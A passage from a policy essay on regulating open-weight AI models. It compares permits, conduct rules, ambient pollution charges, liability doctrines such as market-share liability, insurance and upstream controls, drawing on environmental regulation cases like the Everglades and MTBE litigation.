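**The UK tool offense.** The British law covers much earlier conduct. It is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The definition includes electronic files, so it should cover altered weights or an add-on trained on one child's photographs. Prosecutors don't have to find any images. Separate offenses cover tools for making fake intimate images, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on these offenses.

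In 2024 a British court used older law to sentence Hugh Nelson to 18 years for offenses that included using software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police found him after he offered to make images for an undercover officer in a chat room. If he had worked alone and sold nothing, they might never have learned of his crimes.

**Fraud and computer crime.** General criminal law is the broadest of these rules. A person who steals money with a cloned voice commits fraud whichever model made the voice, so prosecutors need to identify the person but not the model. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion, and only a tiny fraction of such complaints lead to charges.

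### Do license terms and model cards change behavior?

Developers can also set their own rules. The copyright license that comes with a model may include an acceptable-use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as fraud or making weapons. A model card is a page that describes the model, often including its risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card and 75 percent had some safety information, but only 21 percent had an acceptable-use policy.

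The safety information is often just a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no details about when its safeguards fail or how anyone tested them. The quality of documentation depended mostly on the developer, and more popular models weren't better documented. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models, which made up 19 percent of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licenses.

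A use policy is also hard to enforce. US courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they never clearly accepted, and someone who downloads a file may never have seen the policy. About 61 percent of the models came with permissive software licenses, which let people use the model for anything, so a separate list of forbidden uses may conflict with the license. Copyright may not protect weights, because it requires a human author. Chae and colleagues propose new licenses that include the use policy. This would fix the conflict, but the developer still couldn't see what people do with their copies.

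License terms influence companies that have lawyers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's advice to businesses, treats the license as the first thing to check before using an open-weight model. It also warns that companies that run a model themselves become responsible for monitoring its use and blocking inappropriate content. This advice might stop a company from putting a customer service bot online with no filter, but a company that follows it was probably not going to commit fraud anyway.

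The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to spell out who should do what. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, published it in November. Under the framework, developers should test what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards, and modifiers, hosts and deployers each need their own internal processes for managing risk.

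The document gives much less guidance on what a five-person deployer should do, and because it is voluntary, it carries no penalties. It also leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Z.ai has an interest in how that question is answered, since a developer doesn't have to bear alone any duty that also falls on modifiers.

Still, the framework could provide a decent best management practice for modifiers. To catch the accidental weakening of safeguards that Tse and colleagues warn about, a modifier could rerun a standard set of safety tests after each round of training and keep a filter that screens requests and answers. The practice would help people who didn't know they had weakened the model, although anyone who wants to remove the filter can easily do so. If repositories ran the tests automatically, modifiers would spend almost no money or effort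 on the practice.

### Should governments regulate use instead of models?

Many opponents of licensing think governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument against California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, comparing an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't know which, and holding it responsible for bombs would mostly reduce the production of harmless goods like blenders.

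Rules of conduct have strong advantages. A law against fake nudes applies equally to Lab A's closed model, Lab C's small foreign one and whatever Firm D builds, so nobody can escape it by training with less compute. It also doesn't burden harmless users, and what it forbids is clear.

One objection to relying on rules without permits is that officials rarely see what people do with a model on their own computers. Suppose 1,000 people use local models to make sexual images of someone they know. If 300 share the images, 100 victims find out, 50 report it and police identify 30 of the people responsible, the chance of getting caught is 3 percent. Denmark avoided this problem with its fertilizer rules because fertilizer has to come from a supplier. People who run a model at home may leave no record except with the site they downloaded it from, and that record doesn't show how they used it.

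How much this matters depends on the harm. A nudified image is a serious violation even if its maker never shares it, but most of the damage that victims describe comes from other people seeing it, and by then there is evidence. Fraud victims usually notice that money is missing, so the harder problem is finding the fraudster. Nudification sites have to advertise to get customers, so regulators can find them as easily as customers can. Conduct rules should work best against such services, provided someone enforces them.

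Rules of conduct work worst against someone secretly preparing an attack. Preparation is usually already a crime, but if nobody notices it until the attack happens, prosecution comes too late for the victims. The UK offense of possessing an AI tool built to make child abuse images partly avoids this problem, because police can act as soon as they find the tool. Lawmakers could ban possession because such a tool has almost no legitimate use. They couldn't easily ban possession of a general model that finds software flaws, since the people who fix those flaws need it too.

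## Can a charge on total harm replace tracing each source?

A regulator who can't see what each farmer does can still measure the total pollution in the river. Segerson (*Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, 1985; journal article, 1988) proposed charging every suspected polluter according to that total, so the regulator doesn't have to trace the pollution to individual farms. Economists call this an ambient charge.

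### How does the charge work?

The regulator sets a target for total pollution and then measures the actual total. Each polluter's payment depends on the difference:

payment = t(x − x∗) + k, if x is above x∗

payment = t(x − x∗), if x is at or below x∗

Here x is the measured total, x∗ is the target, and t is the charge for each unit above the target. The fixed penalty k applies whenever the total exceeds the target by any amount. When the total is below the target, the payment is negative, so each polluter receives t(x∗ − x).

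To find the right t, leave out the fixed penalty and consider one farmer deciding how much to cut. Each unit the farmer cuts lowers the total by one and so saves the farmer t. A farmer who wants to save money will keep cutting until the next unit would cost more than t. Society wants the farmer to continue until the next unit would cost more than the damage it does, which we can call d:

the farmer stops where: cost of cutting one more unit = t

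society wants the farmer to stop where: cost of cutting one more unit = d

The two agree only if t = d. The number of other farmers doesn't matter, because a unit of nitrogen does the same damage whether one farm or fifty drain into the river. Each farmer therefore has to pay for the full damage from an extra unit, not just a share of it.

The fixed penalty, k, can also work alone. If cutting the last unit worth cutting costs $10 and raises the chance of meeting the target by 2 percentage points, k has to be $10 ÷ 0.02, or $500.

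All of these payments depend partly on the weather, since a storm can push the total over the target in a year when every farmer was careful. But farmers can choose the cheapest methods for their own land, and they have a reason not to spread fertilizer just before rain. Segerson acknowledged that the regulator needs a lot of information to set the rates, including estimates of the damage and of farmers' costs of preventing it.

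### An example with three farms

Suppose three farms each put 20 units of nitrogen into a lake, and each unit does $10 of damage. A farm can cut its first unit for $1, its second for $2, and so on. For simplicity, the target is zero, so the farms pay for all the pollution.

| Charge to each farm, per unit of total pollution | Units each farm cuts | Total pollution | Damage | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
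| None | 0 | 60 | $600 | $0 |
| $3.33 (a third of the damage) | 3 | 51 | $510 | $510 |
| $10 (the full damage) | 10 | 30 | $300 | $900 |

Charging each farm a third of the total damage deters too little, though it looks fair because the farms together pay exactly for the damage. A farm would have to spend $4 to cut its fourth unit and would save only $3.33, even though the cut prevents $10 of damage. Charging each farm for all of the damage gets each one to cut ten units, but it collects three times the damage.

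A higher target reduces the payments. If the target is 30 units, the farms owe nothing when they meet it. If a storm then raises the total to 36, each farm pays $60, and the government collects $180 for $60 of extra damage. If the total falls to 24, the government pays out $180 for a $60 benefit. *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) discusses another solution, which is to give each polluter a flat rebate. With a target of zero, a rebate of $200 per farm and a total of 30 units, the farms would pay $300 in all, and each would still save $10 for every unit it cut.

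Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, had already found this problem in teams of workers. If three partners split their income equally, a partner whose extra work brings in $300 keeps only $100 of it, and so works too little. Changing the shares doesn't help, because each partner would need to keep all of every extra dollar to have the full incentive, and the partners have only that one dollar to divide. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that this short argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and that the general result takes a longer proof. Holmstrom's solution was to bring in an outsider who can take in or pay out the difference, which is the government's role under an ambient charge.

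### What happened in the laboratory?

Economists have tested these charges in experiments where volunteers play polluters and earn more money if they choose well. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, a 1998 working paper that became a 2002 article, Spraggon tried four versions and found that some could bring a group to the target. Individuals often didn't do what the theory predicted, even when their group did. In *Exogenous targeting instruments for eliciting efficiency in groups* (1999), Spraggon attributed this to mistakes and a preference for equal outcomes.

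In *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2002) tested the charge paired with a subsidy, the fixed penalty, and a combination of the two. In sessions without discussion, only the charge paired with a subsidy achieved the target. Under a fixed penalty, someone who expects the others to miss the target has no reason to cut pollution at all. When participants could talk, the fixed penalty and the combination worked much better, but groups facing the charge paired with a subsidy cut pollution far too much.

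If the three farms act together, each unit of pollution they cut saves them a combined $30 in charges, although it would have done only $10 of damage. They would therefore stop polluting altogether, and each would spend $20 cutting its last unit to prevent $10 of damage.

*An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed several later tests of the charge, including *Exploring the Performance of Ambient-Based Policy Instruments* (Poe, Schulze and colleagues, 2004), and concluded that a charge on each unit of pollution above a threshold brings pollution to about the right level. But collusion remained a problem in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), where groups of six kept pollution close to the best level when they couldn't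 communicate and well below it when they could.

A regulator can correct for collusion by dividing the charge by the number of polluters. The $3.33 charge that was too weak for three farms acting separately is exactly right when they act together. But the regulator has to know whether the polluters are colluding, and Millock and Salanié show in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* that ambient charges work much less well when the regulator doesn't know.

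Cooperation is also fragile. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016) tested the divided charge in *Nonpoint source pollution* on 192 students in groups of eight. The best total was 64 units, and purely selfish play would have produced 152. Groups that couldn't communicate averaged 110, and groups that could chat for free averaged 85. When the chat cost money, the average was 91, and the improvement over groups that couldn't communicate was no longer statistically significant. Groups that could vote on whether to hold an expensive chat approved one on only one of 16 occasions.

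In a later experiment, reported in *Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group* (2021), Sarr, Bchir and colleagues found that people chose the best level 79 percent of the time in groups of four and 60 percent in groups of eight. The rate for groups of eight rose to 85 percent when people had less to lose by cooperating alone. Still, thousands of strangers are unlikely to cooperate if doubling a group from four to eight can weaken cooperation this much.

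### The Everglades farm program

Florida has had something close to an ambient charge since the 1990s. Farms south of Lake Okeechobee, which mostly grow sugarcane, drain toward the Everglades, a marsh where phosphorus from fertilizer harms the native plants. The Everglades Forever Act of 1994 requires the farms as a group to keep their phosphorus at least 25 percent below what they released in 1979–1988. If the farming methods of that period would have released 100 tons in a given year, the limit is 75 tons. The farms pay a land tax that, according to Karp, rises if the group fails to reduce its phosphorus.

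The farms have met the target every year since 1996, according to the water management district's figures in South Central Florida Life. Florida Politics reports that they cut phosphorus by 57 percent on average and by 62 percent in the year to April 2025. The next year they cut it by 65 percent, according to Florida Farm Bureau's *Everglades Farmers Nearly Triple Phosphorus Reduction Goal* (2026). Even in a year with a wet winter, they cut it by 46 percent, according to Lake Okeechobee News' *South Florida farmers top water quality standards*.

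It is hard to say how much of this the tax achieved, because Florida also requires each farm to have a permit and follow approved practices. Farms that are 57 percent below the baseline are also unlikely to miss a 25 percent target, so the threat of a higher tax probably isn't what keeps them there. The program is better evidence that a government can judge farms as a group for thirty years than that the charge reduces pollution.

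The target was also too lenient to protect the marsh. The runoff passes through five artificial wetlands that remove more phosphorus, and new limits on the water leaving them took effect in May 2026. The yearly average must never exceed 19 parts per billion, and it may exceed 13 in no more than three years out of five. Only one of the five wetlands has stayed below 13, and the other four have repeatedly exceeded 19 in recent years, according to WGCU's *Florida on track to flunk Everglades pollution rules* (2026). The advocacy group Friends of the Everglades told Inside Climate News that there isn't enough wetland to treat the water from 400,000 acres of sugarcane.

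### Could a group of AI companies pay such a charge?

These economists wrote about pollution, so applying their work to open-weight models is an extrapolation. A regulator would need a total that it can measure and a closed list of payers, so that nobody can escape the charge by leaving. There must also be few enough payers that each can affect the total. Karp points out that drivers are so numerous that each can reasonably treat total car pollution as fixed, so an ambient charge would probably not change how much they drive. If the regulator divides the charge to keep it affordable, the payers must also be able to influence one another.

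People who upload altered models to a repository don't meet most of these conditions. Since nobody can measure all the harm AI does, the regulator would have to base the charge on something narrower, such as downloads of models that imitate real people. Uploaders could lower that number by sharing the files privately, which wouldn't help the victims. They could also leave and come back under new names. There are also far too many uploaders for the charge to work. If there were 100,000 of them and harm exceeded the target by $1 million, the full charge would require each uploader to pay $1 million. Dividing the charge would lower it to $10 each, but an uploader who prevented $100 of harm would then save only a tenth of a cent.

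A collective charge is for when the regulator can measure the total harm but not each person's part. It isn't necessary here, because a repository can see who uploaded each file. If the repository can recognize a model that imitates a real person, it can remove the file or penalize the uploader.

Hosting firms, such as inference services, are more promising. Suppose a law licensed ten of them to run open-weight image models, and analysts could trace a fake sexual image to one of these models but not to the firm that ran it. The target is 4,000 reported fakes a year, each doing $1,000 of harm, and victims report 4,500. If each firm is charged for all the harm above the target, it pays $500,000, and the government collects $5 million for $500,000 of excess harm. At a tenth of that rate, each firm pays $50,000. But a firm that prevents one more fake then saves only $100, so it won't buy a filter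 that costs $300 per fake prevented. If all ten firms agree to buy the filter, each saves $1,000 for every $300 it spends, because the fakes the other firms prevent also reduce its charge.

Ten firms might well reach such an agreement. They could adopt the same filter, warn each other about abusive customers and report a member that cheats. They could also set up an organization to collect the money and check on members, as California's grower coalitions have. But differences in size could cause problems. Spraggon (2003), in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that groups of unequal polluters could reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

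The total is the harder problem, because people can run the same image models at home and their fakes would count against the ten firms. A firm's charge would not fall if it turned away an abusive customer who then downloaded the model and made the same image. In Florida, by contrast, the water district can measure the farming area's total runoff because it leaves through known canals and pumps. The number of reports also rises when victims learn where to complain, and a charge on reports would give firms a reason to make complaining difficult.

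A regulator could instead send each firm the same harmful requests and count how many it carries out. That would avoid most of these problems, but it would also show how each firm did, so the regulator could fine careless firms directly instead of charging the whole group. A small group charge might still be a useful addition. For example, every firm's license fee could rise from $50,000 to $75,000 if the group failed too many tests overall, which would give careful firms a reason to help or report careless ones.

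A charge on total harm would not work for rare disasters. The measured total would be zero in nearly every year, so firms would pay nothing in those years, however careless they were.

### Is it fair to charge careful users?

Suppose nine of the ten hosting firms block every harmful request and the tenth is responsible for all 500 fakes above the target. At the full rate, each careful firm still pays $500,000. Sarr and colleagues think collective penalties this large are unlikely to be politically feasible. Careful firms might also give up their licenses, leaving the careless ones as the license holders.

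Segerson suggested setting different rates for different polluters, partly to reward those who do more than their share. A regulator could also exempt firms that pass an audit, but each exemption requires the inspections that the charge was supposed to make unnecessary. Setting the target at a level the group can reach also helps, because then nobody pays in a normal year.

The objection is weaker when the payers have some power over each other. A hosting firm that can inspect the other firms, or vote to expel one, has some responsibility for what the group does. A novelist who runs a model at home has no such power over a blackmailer who uses the same model. Charging the novelist for the blackmail would tax use of the model without giving either of them a reason to behave differently.

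## Whom can liability reach?

A lawsuit can make the person who caused a harm pay for it while leaving careful users alone. It doesn't require permits or inspectors, since victims and their lawyers do the investigating. But they have to find someone to sue, prove their case and collect the money, which is often impossible when the harm comes from many scattered sources.

### What does a plaintiff have to prove?

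In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it by acting carelessly, and so caused damage that the law compensates. When pollution comes from many scattered sources, the claim usually fails on causation, because a town downstream can't prove which farms its nitrate came from.

Des Moines Water Works, which supplies about half a million people in Iowa, tried to get around this problem in 2015 by suing ten drainage districts rather than the farmers. Drainage districts are local public bodies that maintain the ditches and pipes carrying water off farmland. The utility wanted the districts to pay for removing nitrate and to get Clean Water Act permits.

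In January 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that the districts were immune from claims for damages. They existed only to keep water flowing and had no power to change how farmers used fertilizer. "Liability follows control," the court wrote. Strand (2017) dismissed the federal case that March in *Bd. of Water Works Trs. of Des Moines v. Sac Cnty*, because the districts could not have fixed the problem even if they had lost. The case had taken two years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but no court considered whether the pipes needed permits (Tidgren, 2017, *Why a Federal Court Dismissed the DMWW Lawsuit*). The utility did not appeal.

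The farmers did control the nitrate, and the utility cited an estimate that 92 percent of it came from unregulated sources, mainly agriculture. But to recover damages from the farmers, the utility would have had to sue thousands of farms and prove how much each had contributed.

### How did courts reach manufacturers?

Judith Sindell blamed her tumor on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, wrote the California Supreme Court's solution, now called market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays according to its share unless it can prove that it didn't make the pills in question:

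payment = damages × company's share of the market

Suppose 100 victims each suffer $1 million of harm, and one company sold 20 percent of the pills. Its pills probably injured about 20 of them, causing $20 million of harm. Under the rule, the company pays each of the 100 victims $200,000, which also comes to $20 million. It therefore pays roughly the right total even though nobody knows which victims it injured. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company may have to pay a plaintiff whose injury it probably had nothing to do with.

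New Hampshire used the same idea against Exxon over MTBE, a gasoline additive that made fuel burn more cleanly. When gasoline leaked from storage tanks, MTBE spread quickly through groundwater and was hard to remove. The state couldn't trace the MTBE to a supplier because gas stations mixed fuel from several companies in the same tanks. A jury put the total damage at $816.8 million and Exxon's share of the gasoline market at 28.94 percent, so Exxon owed about $236 million. *The State of New Hampshire v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (Dalianis, 2015), a decision of the state's supreme court, upheld the award. The state did not have to identify whose gasoline polluted each well, but it had to prove that Exxon had been careless or had sold a defective product.

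Exxon blamed the gas stations that spilled the fuel. The jury rejected that argument, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal (Insurance Journal, 2016). New York City also won a $104.69 million judgment against Exxon over MTBE (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *In re*, 2013).

Such cases are slow. New Hampshire's took more than a decade and involved over nine million pages of documents, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *State Prevails on $236 Million MtBE Decision Before the NH Supreme Court* (2015). Other suppliers paid $90 million to settle before trial.

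The largest payments have come from settlements over PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in firefighting foam and many other products. 3M agreed to pay public water systems up to $12.5 billion over 13 years (3M, 2024). The deal covered about 12,000 systems, and 3M announced it on the eve of the first trial, according to JD Supra's *Judge Richard Gergel Approves $12.5B*. DuPont agreed to pay another $1.185 billion, according to Fox Rothschild's *New Deadlines for Phase One Class Members in the AFFF Multi-District Litigation* (2024). 3M did not admit liability (Reuters, 2023), so the settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid a trial but doesn't show how a court would have ruled.

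All these claims were against a fairly small number of wealthy companies. The product itself did the damage, without anyone intending harm, and one company's version was about as dangerous as another's. Sales records could show each company's market share. In the water cases, a state or utility also had losses large enough to justify years of litigation. MTBE could also be replaced, for example with ethanol, whereas a fertilizer company can't remove the nitrogen that makes its product work.

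Exxon no longer controlled its gasoline when the tanks leaked, but it had controlled what went into it. That distinguishes the New Hampshire case from the Iowa one, where the drainage districts never had any say over fertilizer. An open-weight developer is more like Exxon in this respect, because it decides how to train the model and whether to release it.

### Whom could the victim of an open-weight model sue?

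| Defendant | Victim's best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Used the model to cause the harm, perhaps deliberately | Hard to find and may have no money |
| Modifier | Removed the safeguards or trained the model on the victim's photographs | Victim has to show that the deployer used this version |
| Host | Kept offering a model after warnings about it | US law shields online platforms from many claims over what users post |
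| Developer | Released a model knowing that people would misuse it | Someone else chose to commit the crime |

The developer is often the easiest defendant to find and the most able to pay. But courts are reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a stranger's deliberate crime. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their claim because the bombers' own acts had caused the deaths. A year later, another appeals court rejected a similar claim over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The plaintiff had argued that fertilizer makers could have used additives to make their product harder to turn into a bomb, an argument similar to saying that an AI developer should have added better safeguards.

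A victim has a better case if the misuse is common and easy to predict. Few fertilizer buyers build bombs, but a developer who releases an image model that undresses people on request can expect many users to use it for that. A developer also can't blame a criminal if the model gives an ordinary user dangerously wrong medical advice.

Market-share liability would suit open-weight models poorly because the models aren't equally dangerous. Suppose three image models account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of downloads, and the developer of the most popular one removed all sexual images from its training data. If victims can't tell which model made the fake sexual images of them, a court that divided damages by downloads would make the most careful developer pay half. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, whereas the companies in *Sindell* had sales figures.

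No court seems to have decided an injury claim against the developer of an open-weight model. The nearest decision, *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), is about copyright. England's High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, were not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because they did not store those photographs. The court did not decide who should pay when somebody uses the model to hurt another person.

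### What changes in Europe on December 9?

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the victim of a defective product has to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence and can sometimes presume a defect in technically complex cases. Software counts as a product, and AI providers count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

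The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified or updated (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the new rules probably don't cover them but could cover a company that sells a heavily altered version in January.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. It's unclear whether Lab B, the hypothetical company that gives away its weights, would qualify. If Lab B also sells support or uses the free model to attract paying customers, a court might consider the release commercial. Taking personal data in exchange for software can also count as commercial activity, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability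 Directive 101 Chart* (2024). Many open-weight developers publish neither their training data nor their training code, so a court might not accept that their models are open source.

Firm D's position is clearer. It substantially alters Lab B's model and sells access, so in Europe it would probably count as the manufacturer of a new product. A hobbyist who gives away an add-on trained on a neighbor's photographs would probably be exempt. A company that builds a foreign model into a product under its own brand is responsible for the whole product, including the model, so it has a reason to choose the model carefully even if no European court can reach the original developer.

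The new rules cover only some of the harms people fear from open models. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Most fraud victims therefore could not use the directive. Medically recognized psychological harm is covered, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, so someone who develops depression after a nudification service makes a fake image of them might have a claim against the service. The EU's ban on systems without reasonable safeguards could help prove a defect. Courts have not yet tested this argument.

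The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps. Lawmakers are now divided over whether to try again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works for a model that fails in normal use but less well for one that somebody altered to commit a crime.

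### Should developers pay for foreseeable misuse?

In the United States, most injury claims fall under state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot, which her son had used heavily before his suicide. The parties later settled. The company ran the chatbot as a service, so the case provides little guidance on weights that strangers have downloaded and altered.

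The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States who could receive lawsuits. This would make it easier to sue Lab C, but the victim might still be unable to collect damages from it.

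AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes holding developers liable when people misuse their models. It lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the places that have tried to establish or expand such liability. The essay argues that closed developers can comply more easily because they control how people use their models, while open developers would face unpredictable claims with no clear way to avoid them. It accepts liability for software with no plausible lawful use.

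The case for developer liability is much the same as Mosk's in *Sindell*. A manufacturer is in the best position to make its product safer and can spread the cost of injuries over its customers, while that cost may ruin an injured person. An open-weight developer may also be the only responsible party with money. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, would divide responsibility by what each party controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, companies for the products they build, and users for deliberate misuse.

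An open-weight developer can't spread costs across its users as easily as a drug company can, because most of them pay nothing. Suppose a release brings users $50 million in benefits and leads to $5 million in harm from misuse, while the developer earns only $1 million from it. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $4 million by releasing the model, so it will keep the weights closed even though the benefits are ten times the harm.

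A complete shield from lawsuits, by contrast, gives developers too little reason to take precautions. Suppose a $300,000 precaution would reduce the harm from $5 million to $2 million. A shielded developer saves money by skipping it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing, so it spends the $300,000, keeps $700,000 and releases the model. The remaining $2 million of harm still falls on victims, unless they can collect from whoever misused the model. Negligence looks better here than full liability or a complete shield, provided developers can tell in advance what courts will consider reasonable.

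A conditional safe harbor could provide that certainty by shielding developers from liability if they complete a published list of precautions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbor for open weights. It would let AI labs cooperate on security in return for releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. As described, this wouldn't stop a victim from suing, but a liability shield could also depend on independent evaluations. The shield would need an exception for developers that conceal test results, and regulators would have to update the list of precautions as people found new ways to remove safeguards.

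### What if the person responsible can't pay?

Suppose a deployer causes $1 million of harm, has $50,000 in assets, and has a 5 percent chance of being traced. If victims win whenever they trace the deployer, then:

expected payment = chance of tracing × money the victim can collect

expected payment = 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500

The deployer expects to pay 0.25 percent of the harm, so a selfish deployer won't spend even $3,000 to prevent all of it. Higher damages wouldn't help because, as with higher fines, the deployer couldn't pay them.

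People who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too few precautions and do too many dangerous things. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. Such people also have little reason to buy insurance, since it would mostly cover damages they could never have paid without it.

A government could require deployers to carry insurance, as most US states require of drivers. The table shows how much a $1 million policy would help.

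| | Chance of tracing | Money available, up to the harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| $1 million policy | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| No insurance, always traced | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 million policy, always traced | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |

Either insurance or better tracing alone raises the expected payment to only 5 percent of the harm, but together they make the deployer or its insurer pay for all of it.

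Insurance also has to reward careful behavior. Suppose a deployer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $1 million harm, and a filter would reduce this to 0.2 percent. With a 5 percent chance of tracing, the insurer expects to pay $500 a year without the filter and $100 with it, so it can offer a discount of up to $400, which may not cover the cost of the filter. If victims could always trace the deployer, the discount could be as much as $8,000. But if the insurer can't check whether the filter is on, everyone pays the same premium, and deployers may become less careful because they no longer risk their own $50,000.

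Like permits, compulsory insurance would mostly reach small businesses that sell access openly. Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate crimes and may be reluctant to cover careless deployers too. Since January 2026, many US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI claims from general business policies.

### Can victims sue thousands of individuals?

The American music industry tried this with people who shared songs online. From 2003 to 2008, record companies sued or threatened to sue roughly 30,000 people. Most settled, typically for $3,000 to $5,000. A few went to trial and lost far more. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs after an appeals court ruling in 2012, far more than she said she could pay.

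The record companies had several advantages over a typical victim of AI misuse. File-sharing programs revealed users' internet addresses, and courts could order internet providers to match these to customers. Copyright law set damages of at least $750 per song, so the companies didn't have to prove how much each person had cost them. A handful of companies owned most of the popular songs, which let them spread their legal costs over thousands of cases.

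Even so, the chance of a lawsuit was small. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2003 that about 26 million American adults shared files online. If the companies pursued 30,000 of them, that was about one in 870. With a typical settlement of $4,000, the expected cost per file sharer was less than $5 over the five years.

The campaign still had some effect at first, perhaps because news coverage made the risk seem larger. In Pew's surveys, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent late that year, although some people may have stopped admitting it. A 2006 study by Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked actual file sharing and found that most of the people it followed shared fewer files after the legal threats, but plenty of music remained available. In 2008 the industry announced that it would stop bringing new mass lawsuits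 and work with internet providers instead.

Suing individuals over open-weight models would be harder, because someone running a model at home doesn't reveal an internet address to victims. It becomes more practical when the person posts or sends the result. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue for at least $150,000 from the people responsible. As with the music cases, a fixed minimum would spare victims from putting a price on the harm. It would help most when the victim already knows who made the image.

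Lawsuits against services can affect many users at once. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software and promotes its use for copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. A nudification site that advertises fake nudes is in a similar position, but a developer that releases a general image model and forbids such uses is not. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which together drew more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California.

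## Can harm be limited before weights are released?

Permits, conduct rules and lawsuits all depend on finding a model's users once its developer has posted the weights. An upstream control avoids that problem by changing or limiting a product before it reaches users. Water regulators have used such controls against pollution from scattered sources with some success.

### Detergent, lawn fertilizer and pesticides

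In the mid to late 1980s, the governments around the Chesapeake Bay restricted phosphates in detergents. Phosphates soften water and help remove grease, but they also feed algae. The concentration of phosphorus reaching sewage plants fell by 25 to 30 percent, according to the Chesapeake Bay Program's *The Phosphorus Detergent Ban*. Consumers paid no more, many plants saved money on treatment, and officials didn't have to monitor how households used detergent.

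A later ban, adopted by seventeen states in 2010 on phosphates in dishwasher detergent, achieved less. Cohen and Keiser, in *The Unintended Consequences of Household Phosphate Bans*, compared sewage plants that already had a legal limit on phosphorus with plants that had none. After the bans, discharges fell by 18 percentage points more at the plants without limits. Plants with a limit had no reason to do better than it required, so when less phosphorus came in, they spent less on treatment. In Minnesota's most polluted waters, where such limits were common, the ban achieved only about 20 percent of the expected reduction. An upstream control therefore helps most where nothing downstream already does the same job. For open-weight models, a control applied before release helps most with people who run a model at home, since a hosting service can add its own filter.

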